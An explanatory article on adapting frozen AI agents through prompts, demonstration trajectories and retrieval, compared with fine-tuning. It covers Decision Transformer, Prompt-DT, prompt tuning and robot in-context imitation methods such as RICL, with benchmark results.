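# Adapting a frozen AI agent through prompts and demonstrations, compared with fine-tuning and retraining

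## Changing an agent's behaviour without changing its weights

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. Examples include game players, robot controllers and language models that operate other software. In most such agents, a neural network chooses the action. Apart from chance, its choice depends only on its input and its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Developers or users can therefore adapt a trained agent to a new task or constraint by training the network further, which changes the weights, or by leaving the weights alone and changing the input. They may add an instruction, a worked example or a record of the agent's earlier attempts.

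A frozen agent is one whose weights stay fixed after its initial training. Its context is everything it reads before choosing an action, although the notation below keeps the current observation separate. In-context adaptation is a task-relevant change in a frozen agent's behaviour caused by evidence or instructions in its context. A weight update is any change to the agent's parameters.

### Tasks, policies and the two routes

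Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t in the environment's current state s_t. It receives a numerical reward r_t, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses episodes with a fixed number of steps H. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Many researchers discount it by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Often the agent cannot see the whole state and receives only an observation o_t, as when a box blocks a robot's camera.

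A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a frozen agent, Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write it as

π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), with θ fixed,

where θ stands for the weights and C_t for the context at step t. Suppose now that the agent has gathered some trajectories τ, that is, recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. On the weight route, training computes a loss L, a number that is large when the network does badly on τ, and takes a small step of size α in the direction that reduces it:

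θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; τ), after which the agent acts by π_θ′(a | o).

The developer can instead put the same trajectories τ in the input as context C and leave θ unchanged, so the agent acts by π_θ(a | o, C). The context affects the agent only while it stays in the input, whereas the developer can discard τ after fine-tuning.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical trade-offs that follow from this difference for language-model agents. Putting experience in the context requires no training, so the agent can use it on the very next task. But the context has limited room, which old and new experience must share, and a longer input takes more computation. Storing experience in the weights uses none of that room, but updating them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

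### How the networks read and how they learn

Most of the agents in this literature are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. A token may be a fragment of a word, a grid coordinate or a reward. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of the tokens before it, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. This operation is called self-attention and is written softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where D is the number of entries in each vector. It lets a reward from two hundred steps ago directly affect the next action, if that reward is still within the context window, the largest number of tokens the network can read at once. GPT-3, the language model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues,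 2020), had a window of 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 worked examples. Later models have much larger windows, but they are still limited.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. A language model is pretrained to predict the next token of a very large body of text. For agents that act in games or simulators, there are two main methods, which *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes as supervised and reinforcement pretraining. In supervised pretraining, the network imitates recorded actions, such as those of an existing learning algorithm. In reinforcement pretraining, it learns by trial and error over many tasks. With either method, the range of tasks and data used, called the pretraining distribution, determines much of what the frozen agent can later do with a context.

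Supervised fine-tuning continues training on examples of the desired output. Brown and colleagues write that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task without being given correct answers, the environment scores the attempt, and the update makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. GRPO, a variant common for language-model agents, takes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the others.

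A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of training. For a d × d weight matrix W, training leaves W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), so that the network computes with W + BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the adapter has 262,144 trainable numbers, under 2% of the about 16.8 million in W. This still counts as a weight update because the adapter changes the effective parameters and takes up no context.

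### Conditioning is not yet adaptation

A policy can accept a context as input and make no use of it. For this reason Run and Ding decline to treat conditioning on a prompt as adaptation in itself. They ask in addition that the context carry evidence from which the model can change its later decisions in a task-relevant direction, and they propose a test. Hold the observation o fixed, swap one context C for another C′, and measure the distance between the two resulting distributions over actions:

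Δ(o; C, C′) = D(π_θ(· | o, C) ‖ π_θ(· | o, C′)).

A large distance between an agent's behaviour in two contexts is necessary but not sufficient for adaptation, since irrelevant text might also change how the agent acts. The expected return must also be higher in the context with better evidence about the current task.

When a scene alone reveals a robot's task, a high success rate is not evidence that the prompt had any effect, so it is worth testing the prompt's effect directly. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes images and a text instruction and outputs motor actions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took policies with success rates above 90% on a popular benchmark and replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "xxx". The arm made nearly the same motion. This was an illustration on individual scenes, not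 a statistical result, but *LangForce* (2026) reports numbers consistent with it. A robot model that never received an instruction, in training or in testing, succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for its counterpart with instructions.

In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut by filling each scene with several objects that the arm could pick up equally well. They fine-tuned a policy called π0.5 on demonstrations from their simulator, then kept 100 scenes fixed and varied only the text. The arm reached the right object in 74% of scenes with the original instruction, and in 72% when the text named a different visible object. With an empty instruction, it still reached for some object in every scene and lifted one in 64%, and naming an object that was not there made hardly any difference. The text steered which object the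 arm reached for but had little effect on whether it grasped anything. It therefore seems better to ask which of an agent's decisions the text can change than to ask whether the agent as a whole adapts.

One way to test whether an agent depends on its context is to remove the evidence from that context. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward to bad choices on new two-armed problems than two standard hand-designed algorithms did. Without the previous reward among its inputs, it performed at chance.

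Run and Ding use the term in-context reinforcement learning only for agents that, like this one, improve through feedback on their own actions. In-context adaptation is a broader term that also covers an agent that changes its behaviour because of one written sentence.

### One agent in a dark grid

Dark Room, a small test environment, illustrates the differences. An agent on a grid can step left, right, up or down, or stay put, and it sees only its own coordinates. One cell is the goal, and every step that ends there earns a reward of 1. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a 9 × 9 grid with 20 steps per episode, while Lee and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid. The example here uses the larger grid and 100 steps per episode, with the agent starting at (0, 0) and the goal at column 7, row 4. The shortest path takes 11 moves,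 so an agent that follows it and then stays on the goal earns a total reward of 90.

With an empty context, each of the 100 cells is equally likely to be the goal. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) notes that when there are as many steps as cells, the best plan is to spend the first episode visiting every cell. An agent that sweeps the grid row by row, reversing direction at the end of each row, reaches the goal on its 47th move. If it then stays there, it collects a total reward of 54, and in the second episode, with the first in its context, it can collect 90. A frozen agent will search like this only if pretraining has equipped it to. By contrast, Lee and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without pretraining and saw no significant progress after 40 episodes.

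A demonstration in the context might show an expert walking to (7, 4) and standing there collecting rewards. The agent could copy the expert's moves, which works only from the same starting cell, or it could identify the cell where the rewards occurred and go there, which works from any starting cell. Lee and colleagues pretrained a transformer to predict the best action from a set of recorded steps. When the context held expert data, the transformer came close to the optimal return on 20 goals absent from its pretraining.

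The agent's own failed attempts are less informative, but zeros are evidence too. Suppose that it has wandered over 30 different cells without reward. The goal cannot be in any of them, so the probability of each remaining cell rises from 1/100 to 1/70. Run and Ding give the general rule, in which ξ is the hidden feature of the task (here the goal's position), p(ξ) its probability beforehand, and the product runs over all the steps in the context:

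b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) ∏ p_ξ(o′, r | o, a).

The network need not carry out this calculation explicitly, but its behaviour has to change as if it did. An agent that revisits the 30 empty cells is conditioning on its history without adapting to it. A single lucky step onto the goal is enough to locate it. When Lee and colleagues filled a frozen transformer's context with random wandering that had an average return of 1.1, the transformer achieved 61.5. It took a direct path whenever the record included a step onto the goal, and it fell short of the optimum presumably because some records included no such step. Laskin and colleagues went further with Algorithm Distillation, a method that trains a network to improve over its own successive attempts.

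The written instruction "the goal is at column 7, row 4" contains all the information the agent needs. But a network that has only processed coordinates, actions and rewards can't use it, because the network has no input for text. Training has to connect words with what happens in the grid. *Text-to-Decision Agent* (2025) describes one method, which pairs each training task's description with recorded states, actions and rewards from that task, and trains the policy to act on new descriptions without any demonstration. An agent built on a language model can read the instruction from the start, but must still turn it into the right moves.

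Fine-tuning can train an agent on one goal or across many. Training on this one goal writes the route into the weights, so the agent earns 90 with an empty context. However, this takes a lot of practice (Lee and colleagues trained PPO for 1,000 episodes on each goal when they used it to generate data), and the agent keeps walking to (7, 4) after the goal has moved. Training across many goals can improve the agent's use of demonstrations instead. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), a language model was fine-tuned on 80 goal positions and then given demonstrations for 20 new ones. It scored about 87, compared with about 92 for a policy that knew the goal and almost nothing for a random one. The model got the new goal positions only from its context. Fine-tuning and demonstrations can therefore work together, and a frozen agent may respond well to its context because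 of earlier fine-tuning.

### Origins

The idea of adapting a model without changing its weights is older than large language models. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trace it to work from 1990 and 2001 on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. These networks could keep improving at new tasks while their weights stayed fixed. In 2016, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, as did Duan, Schulman and colleagues separately in *RL²*. In RL², a slow algorithm trains the weights over many tasks, while the hidden state persists between episodes of the same task and does the fast learning there. The objective is the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so early exploration that raises later rewards needs no separate incentive, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.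 On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network's average total reward was 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a classical near-optimal strategy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did worse, averaging 438.9 against 463.7. With GPT-3 in 2020, the information about a new task was in readable text instead of a hidden state. Brown and colleagues specified tasks by an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction and one example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit (few-shot), all without a weight update. Few-shot results sometimes matched those of fine-tuned systems but remained well behind on many tasks. A year later, Decision Transformer treated control as sequence modelling. As Laskin and colleagues describe it, the model learned a policy for a single task by predicting the actions in recorded trajectories, given the return each had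 achieved. Because trajectories could now be handled as sequences, like sentences, Prompt-DT (2022) could use short segments of demonstrations from a new task as the prompt for that task.

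## Recorded trajectories as prompts

Decision Transformer learns offline, which means from a fixed set of recordings and without acting in the environment during training. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, write each recording as

τ = (R̂_1, s_1, a_1, R̂_2, s_2, a_2, …), with R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T.

R̂_t is the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in the episode. It replaces the single reward r_t so that the user can later specify the future return they want. The network reads the last K steps, or 3K tokens, and is trained to predict the recorded action at each state.

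### A requested return as a prompt

After training, the user sets the first return-to-go, which might be 90 in the dark grid of the previous section. The program subtracts each reward as it arrives, so an agent that has collected 30 receives a return-to-go of 60. Chen and colleagues describe the requested return as "acting as a prompt for generation". In their tests, the achieved return rose and fell with the requested one on every task, and the two matched almost perfectly in the Atari game Pong and two simulated running tasks.

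The requested return seems to work largely by selecting which recordings the network imitates. On nine sets of locomotion data, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for a network that imitated all the recordings without a return as input. But on a similar group of tasks, imitating only the best 10% of the data did about as well as Decision Transformer (56.7 against 56.1). Requesting a return was more useful when data were scarce. In the Atari game Breakout, a network that imitated the best 10% of a small dataset had too little to learn from and scored 28.5, while Decision Transformer learned from the whole dataset and scored 267.5.

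A high return can also come from luck. By Bayes' rule, a network that has learned the recordings perfectly chooses actions with probability

P(a | s, R̂) ∝ P(a | s) · P(R̂ | s, a).

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 0.5, but every recording with a return of 5 contains it, so asking the agent for a return of 5 makes it gamble every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar case in which more data does not help. The survey also cites a 2022 proof that return requests recover the best policy only under strict conditions, including nearly deterministic environments. The method also can't reliably combine the good first half of one recording with the good second half of another.

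The network takes the returns-to-go of earlier steps as input, along with the current one. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that the earlier ones are redundant, because the difference between two successive returns-to-go is a past reward, and the agent can't infer anything more about the current state from past rewards. This holds for a single task with a fixed reward rule, but when the rule varies between tasks, past rewards are evidence of which task the agent faces.

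### Prompt-DT step by step

A requested return doesn't identify a task, since a walking robot could be asked for 500 points whichever way it is meant to walk. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, therefore placed pieces of a demonstration before the agent's recent history. Their model, Prompt-DT, takes a prompt of J segments with H steps each, or K* = J × H steps, followed by K steps of history. Each step again consists of a return-to-go, a state and an action, so the whole input has 3(K* + K) tokens, or 75 with the usual 5 steps of prompt and 20 of history.

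Each training batch mixes all the training tasks. For each task, the program draws a stretch of history from the task's recordings and a prompt from its demonstrations. The network predicts the actions in both, and the update reduces the squared error. Because the tasks are mixed, the network can lower its error by using the prompt to tell them apart. For a new task, the user supplies a few demonstration steps and a target return, and the weights do not change. The history starts as zeros and fills up as the agent acts.

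Xu and colleagues tested Prompt-DT on five families of simulated tasks:

- Cheetah-dir, in which a two-legged robot runs forwards or backwards;
- Cheetah-vel, in which it holds one of 40 target speeds, five of them absent from training;
- Ant-dir, in which a four-legged robot runs in one of 50 directions, again with five held out;
- Dial, in which an arm reaches for a number on a keypad, with six numbers for training and four for testing;
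- Meta-World reach, in which an arm moves to a point in space, with 15 points for training and five for testing.

Cheetah-dir has only two tasks, both used in training, so success on it shows that a prompt can select a learned behaviour, not that it can produce a new one.

Removing the prompt but keeping the return request greatly lowered performance in all five families. The agent still had its past returns-to-go as evidence about the task, but evidently made little use of them. Removing the return request but keeping the prompt made a clear difference only in Dial, so the request was mostly unnecessary when the prompt showed an expert.

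The comparison with weight updates depends on how much data the updates get. Given only as many steps as the prompt contained, fine-tuning did worse than prompting in every family. So did MACAW, a method that trains a network to adapt after a few updates, in most of them. With much more data, fine-tuning caught up. These are the 2022 returns, where higher is better and the Cheetah-vel scores are penalties for missing the target speed:

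| Data from the test task | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 2 steps | 926 | −45.3 | 410 |
| Prompt of 5 steps | 927 | −37.9 | 367 |
| Prompt of 10 steps | 925 | −38.4 | 383 |
| Prompt of 40 steps | 927 | −34.4 | 324 |
| Fine-tuning, batches of 1,280, 100 updates | 930 | −32 | 470 |

Prompting thus needed far less data, but on Ant-dir it also levelled off well below what fine-tuning could reach.

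Longer prompts helped somewhat on Cheetah-vel but hurt performance on Ant-dir, where Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the supposedly expert episodes were poor. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), which prompts a Decision Transformer with segments meant to keep it safe, also found no consistent difference between prompts of 3, 5 and 10 steps.

The quality of the prompt mattered more than its length. On Cheetah-vel, Xu and colleagues trained separate models on expert, medium and random recordings, then gave each model prompts of all three kinds. The expert-trained model did well with expert or medium prompts and badly with random ones. The random-trained model did not improve even with an expert prompt. A good demonstration could produce competent running only if the model had already learned it in training. Prompt-DT also failed on ML10, a benchmark of more varied manipulation tasks.

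### Why a few steps can be enough

A five-step prompt only has to supply what differs between tasks, because the skill of running is common to all of them and is already in the weights. Choosing between forwards and backwards takes one bit of information, and choosing among 40 equally likely speeds takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Five steps are far too few for the model to run just by imitating them. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Cheetah-vel with 200-step episodes, so the prompt shows the robot in only a few of the positions it will pass through.

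A single expert step can contain that much. The state includes the robot's speed, which is close to the target when an expert is in mid-run. Two successive steps also give a reward, since R̂*_j − R̂*_{j+1} = r*_j, where asterisks mark steps in the prompt. In Cheetah-vel, that reward depends on how far the speed is from the target. The order of the steps hardly matters here, but Xu and colleagues expect it to matter more in tasks such as using several tools in sequence.

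The trouble starts when a prompt fits two tasks equally well. With b(ξ) as before for the probability of task ξ given the context, let a_ξ be the average recorded action for that task in the current state. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is then

â = Σ b(ξ) a_ξ.

Confusing two tasks does much harm only when they look alike in the prompt but require very different actions. If one task requires a push of +1 and the other a push of −1, and the prompt leaves them equally likely, the best prediction is the average, 0, which is wrong for both. If the tasks instead had target speeds of 1.4 and 1.5, using the average would do little harm.

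Some parts of a demonstration show less clearly than others which task is being performed. Two simulated cheetahs accelerating from rest towards different speeds move in much the same way, so only the returns-to-go distinguish them. Prompt-DT still draws its segments at random from the demonstrations, a weakness that Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards bandit-based prompt-tuning for in-the-wild foundation agents*.

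### Separating the task from the next move

One remedy is to give the network two kinds of prompt. In *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer*, Wang, Wang and Qi (2024) compress a demonstration into one global token by passing each transition between steps through a small learned layer and averaging the results. This token stays in front of the history for the whole episode. The second prompt changes with the agent's situation. At every step, the program looks up the three demonstration steps whose state and return-to-go are closest to the current ones, averages them and adds the result to the current tokens.

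Removing each part in turn showed that they serve different purposes. Removing the global token cut the return on Cheetah-dir from 959 to 681, because the agent confused the two directions, while removing the retrieved steps cut it only to 950. The retrieved steps mattered more on Cheetah-vel, where the tasks resemble each other. The score there fell from −26.7 to −47.8 without them, but only to −33.0 without the global token. The full model beat Prompt-DT on all seven task families, though some of the margins were small. The lookup makes the agent slower. Five episodes of Ant-dir took 13.8 seconds instead of 8.1, though this was partly because episodes lasted longer under the better policy.

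In *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer*, Yang and Xu (2024) started from the weights of DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million parameters. They replaced its word input and output with layers for states, actions and returns, then trained low-rank adapters on the control tasks. They added a second loss that trains the network to distinguish tasks by their prompts. One version of this loss trains it to identify the training task from the prompt alone.

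The better of their two versions raised the return from 934 to 952 on Cheetah-dir and from 396 to 412 on Ant-dir, but on Meta-World reach it scored 528, compared with 692 for plain Prompt-DT. The clearer benefit may be that the method needs less data. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Yang and Xu report matching Prompt-DT on some tasks with a tenth of the recordings.

### Whether the agents use their prompts

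*LLM-Driven Policy Diffusion* (2025) describes a different kind of policy, which is prompted with both text and a trajectory. Removing both prompts lowered its success rate on manipulation tasks, with the largest drop on tasks absent from training. Because both were removed at once, the result doesn't show how much the trajectory contributed.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues ran Prompt-DT on recordings of mixed quality, with and without a few trajectories from the test task. The trajectories raised its return from 396 to 509 on Ant-dir and from 867 to 973 on Meta-World. However, they also compared a policy that takes its task from language, and its return on Meta-World rose too, from 910 to 1,132, so some of the improvement may come from something other than reading a demonstration. Swapping in another task's prompt, as in Run and Ding's test, would be a more direct check.

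In that study, the new method, CoTA-DT, scored 1,403 on Meta-World, well ahead of Prompt-DT with the same trajectories available. CoTA-DT compresses recent steps into a task code of 64 numbers and is trained to make that code agree with a written description of the task. For a new task, it first derives the code from the description, then recomputes it from what happens as the agent acts. When it had seen no trajectories, removing the training that ties codes to descriptions reduced its Meta-World return from 1,293 to 868. This suggests that written descriptions can clarify some of what short recordings leave ambiguous.

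An atypical demonstration may work better than a typical one, even for an agent that reads its prompt correctly. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin that lands heads either 20% or 70% of the time. The user wants the model to behave like the 70% coin. Each head in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Ten flips with seven heads, a typical sample from that coin, give odds of about 339 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1.

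They found the same effect in an agent that plays a two-armed bandit. They pretrained networks on players of every skill level, from random to expert, with a prompt of eight pulls to indicate the player's skill. The arms' payouts changed after the prompt, so only the skill carried over. They searched all possible prompts, and the best ones showed a player who hardly explored and kept choosing the winning arm. Expert demonstrations led to lower returns, presumably because the weak players in the pretraining data chose at random, which made persistence a clear sign of skill. The best prompt therefore depends on the pretraining distribution, which the user often does not know.

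### Optimising the prompt with the policy frozen

If the best prompt is hard to guess, a program can search for it. *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking* (2023) creates several variants of a demonstration segment by adding random noise. It ranks the variants by how well the frozen policy predicts recorded actions when prompted with each one, or by how much reward the policy earns. It uses the ranking to estimate how to improve the prompt, makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process.

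The result of such a search depends on where it starts. In *Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that prompts initialized from random-quality segments seldom became as good as those initialized from expert segments. They instead train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data in small steps, to generate the prompt. One loss keeps the generated prompt similar to recorded segments, and another measures the frozen policy's errors when it is given that prompt. If the gradients of the two losses conflict, the method removes the part of the second gradient that opposes the first.

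The method in *Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits* (Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) leaves the recorded steps unchanged and learns which segments to put in the prompt. Choosing from 100 candidate segments for each of four places gives 100 million possible prompts. The method treats this choice as a bandit problem and scales only linearly with prompt size. It uses the frozen policy's internal features to help predict which segments will earn a high return, and it outperformed earlier prompt-tuning methods.

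The measured gains from the ranking method are modest. On Ant-dir, Wang, Wang and Qi reported returns of 379 for the ranking method, 376 for plain Prompt-DT and 373 for fine-tuning the whole network on the same few demonstrations. On a walking robot with altered physical parameters, tuning the prompt and fine-tuning the network each raised the return from 347 to 369. With so little data, the two methods performed about equally well.

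Prompt tuning lies between prompting and training. Like training, it solves an optimisation problem for each task:

p* = argmax_p J(π_θ(· | p, ·)), with θ fixed,

where p is the prompt and J the expected return. It needs recordings or trial runs from the task and takes time before the agent can start. Like prompting, it leaves the policy's weights alone, so the user can restore the old behaviour by deleting p, or switch tasks by loading another prompt. It also has much less to adjust. In Cheetah-vel a state has 20 numbers and an action 6, so a five-step prompt with its returns-to-go has 135 adjustable numbers, while the small transformer in Prompt-DT has roughly 590,000 weights in its main layers if these have standard proportions. What so few numbers can make a fixed network do is partly a mathematical question, which a later section takes up. The prompt doesn't have to remain a possible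 recording, either. Once an optimiser has altered its states and actions, it may show movements that no robot could make, and a person can no longer read it as a demonstration.

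## Demonstrations for robot policies

Prompt-DT had a complete description of the state and a reward at every step. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that both are hard to obtain for a physical robot, so its demonstrations contain no rewards. Demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm by remote control while a program records the camera images, the arm's position and the commands. When a frozen policy performs a new task from such recordings, researchers call it in-context imitation learning.

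A demonstration has to specify whatever the scene leaves unclear about the task. In their survey *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to show it the packing order. They add that how a policy uses context depends on the relationships it learned in training.

### Ways to represent a demonstration

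In *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Di Palo and Johns (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, without giving it any robot training. Their program turns each demonstration into numbers written as text. A depth camera takes one picture at the start of the episode, and a vision network finds points that recur across the demonstrations, such as the handle of a mug. Each point becomes three coordinates. The program describes each gripper position with three points fixed to the gripper, which makes nine numbers, and adds a tenth for open or closed. Fewer numbers could describe the position, but using points puts the objects and the actions in the same coordinate system, which makes the pattern easier to continue.

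The prompt contains up to ten such pairs of object points and gripper movements, followed by the object points of the new scene. The model continues the text with a movement. With few demonstrations, this method matched or beat diffusion policies, a leading kind of network trained by imitation. However, the robot observed the scene only once per episode, so it could not react if an object moved later. A newer language model may not benefit from demonstrations in the same way. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra as a direct robot policy, in which a single demonstration brought no overall gain.

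Fu and colleagues instead trained a transformer, ICRT, on the recordings themselves. Each time step becomes two tokens, one for the camera images and arm position and one for the action. Each 512-step training sequence joins up to about five demonstrations of the same task, and the first few serve as the prompt. The loss includes only the actions after the prompt. At run time, the network stores its earlier computations and processes only the new token, so it can output actions 39.6 times a second and correct the arm's movement while it is underway.

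The choice of scenes mattered as much as the training loss. Many recordings in DROID, a large public collection, show scenes where only one task is possible, and a network trained on them can learn to ignore the prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore added 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks, in scenes that always allowed more than two tasks. The tasks not seen in training involve unfamiliar objects but familiar movements, such as picking up a cube after training on picking up a toy tiger.

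*Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) represents the demonstrations, current observation and actions as a graph, and trains a diffusion model to generate the graph. One or two demonstrations are enough for a new task. The training data are arbitrary movements generated in a simulator, so the supply is practically unlimited.

*REGENT* (2024) describes an agent that retrieves only the recorded steps most similar to its current situation, rather than reading whole demonstrations. A simple program that copied the action of the single nearest step matched or exceeded leading generalist agents in unseen environments. *RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), short for "retraining for in-context learning", applied retrieval to π0-FAST, an existing vision-language-action model. As the name suggests, the method includes a retraining phase, and most of the other methods in the table need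 a similar one.

| Method | What the model reads | Training that teaches it to use demonstrations | Demonstrations of a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint Action Tokens | 3D points as text | None beyond language pretraining | Up to 10 |
| ICRT | Whole recordings | About 3,100 recordings | One or more |
| Instant Policy | A graph | Simulated movements | 1 or 2 |
| REGENT | Nearest recorded steps | 145 simulated tasks and games | A few |
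| RICL | Four nearest frames | 400 demonstrations | 10 to 20 |

For the last four methods, "without fine-tuning" therefore applies only after the new task arrives. There are exceptions among vision-language-action models too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-VLA*, added retrieval to two existing policies without this kind of training. Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does Retrieval Help?* that this method feeds retrieved information directly into the action prediction, so the policy does not have to learn to read demonstrations.

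### One control step in RICL

Suppose that a user has recorded 20 demonstrations of a new task. The system of Sridhar and colleagues then repeats the following steps until the episode ends:

1. Three cameras photograph the scene from above, from the side and from the wrist. DINOv2, a frozen vision network, turns the top image into a vector z_t, called an embedding.
2. The program computes the distance d_i = ‖z_t − z_i‖ to every frame i of the 20 demonstrations and fetches the four nearest. This takes less than a millisecond.
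3. It places these four frames before the current observation, nearest first. Each frame comes with its images, the arm's position, the instruction and the actions that the demonstrator took next.
4. The policy computes probabilities for each action token, and the program mixes them with the nearest frame's action a′.
5. The resulting tokens decode into 15 successive actions, each consisting of seven joint velocities and a gripper position. The robot carries out the first three and returns to step 1. Once the policy predicts a grasp, it carries out eight at a time.

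The mixture in step 4 is

P = e^(−λd) · onehot(a′) + (1 − e^(−λd)) · π_θ(four frames, observation),

where onehot(a′) puts all the probability on the copied action, d is the distance to the nearest frame and λ = 10. If the scene is almost identical to a recorded one, the robot mostly copies. At a distance of about 0.07, copying and the network's own prediction have equal weight, and at 0.46 the copied action has only 1% of it. The four extra frames make the input four times as long, but an episode takes only about a third longer.

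Sridhar and colleagues prepared the policy with a training step they call priming. They collected 20 demonstrations for each of 20 simple tasks, mostly moving objects or putting them in a bowl. They used each recorded state as a practice observation and retrieved its four neighbours from the other 19 demonstrations of that task. Training on these examples changed the weights of the policy's language model but not those of its image encoder.

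They tested the primed policy on eight tasks with unfamiliar objects, movements or variants of known objects, with ten attempts at each. The original policy completed 2.5% of the attempts, while the primed policy completed 31.25% with 20 demonstrations to retrieve from. The difference was larger in the early stages of a task, where the rates reached 21.25% and 83.75%. Demonstrations evidently helped the arm go to the right object more than they helped it finish the task. For instance, the original policy went to a toy duck when asked to pick up a toy ball. With only five demonstrations, the primed policy began to behave like the original.

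The robot did not always imitate the demonstrations it retrieved. In all 20 demonstrations of moving an idli plate, which has hollows for steaming rice cakes, the demonstrator put the gripper into the hollows. The policy sometimes closed the gripper and pushed the plate from the side instead. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the context brought out a skill already in the weights. Consistent with this, the system rarely learned tasks far beyond what the original policy could do and struggled with very new movements, such as a tennis forehand.

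### Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations

Sridhar and colleagues also used the same 20 demonstrations as training data. The original policy, fine-tuned on them for 1,000 steps per task, succeeded in 31.67% of attempts, practically the same as the primed policy that only retrieved them. When they fine-tuned the primed policy and let it keep retrieving, its success rate rose to 61.67%. They suspect it did better because it could focus on interpolating between retrieved examples instead of memorising them.

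These percentages are rough. The two fine-tuning results match 19 and 37 successes in 60 attempts, but the 31.25% comes from 80 attempts, which could not produce either fine-tuning percentage, so the averages probably cover different sets of tasks. Retrieval avoids the training run, but someone still has to record the demonstrations. *REGENT* reports a larger advantage for in-context demonstrations. Its agent outperformed other generalist agents even after those agents had been fine-tuned on demonstrations from the new environments, although it also differed from them in design and pretraining data.

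### Similar demonstrations and useful ones

RICL retrieves the frames that look most like the current scene. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether those frames are the ones that help. They used a third-party version of RICL built for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and already primed on 12 tasks. They kept the weights fixed and changed only the pool of demonstrations from which the policy retrieves.

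In the first test, the policy received another task's demonstrations, which is close to the test that Run and Ding propose. Success fell from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight tasks absent from priming, and from 87.9% to 1.7% on the 12 primed tasks. Whenever the policy succeeded with the wrong demonstrations, it also succeeded in the paired episode with the right ones. The drop on the primed tasks is more surprising, because the wrong demonstrations overrode both the policy's training on those tasks and the correct instruction, which it still received.

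Next they measured how useful each demonstration was. For every task they drew 60 random pools of five from the 20 available demonstrations and ran the policy ten times with each pool. They then fitted a linear model, roughly

V(S) ≈ c + Σ φ_i, summed over the demonstrations i in pool S,

where V(S) is the success rate with pool S, c a constant and φ_i the usefulness of demonstration i. Each demonstration appears in 15 of the 60 pools on average, so its score reflects about 150 attempts in varying company. The scores are relative, because in a pool of fixed size one demonstration always displaces another.

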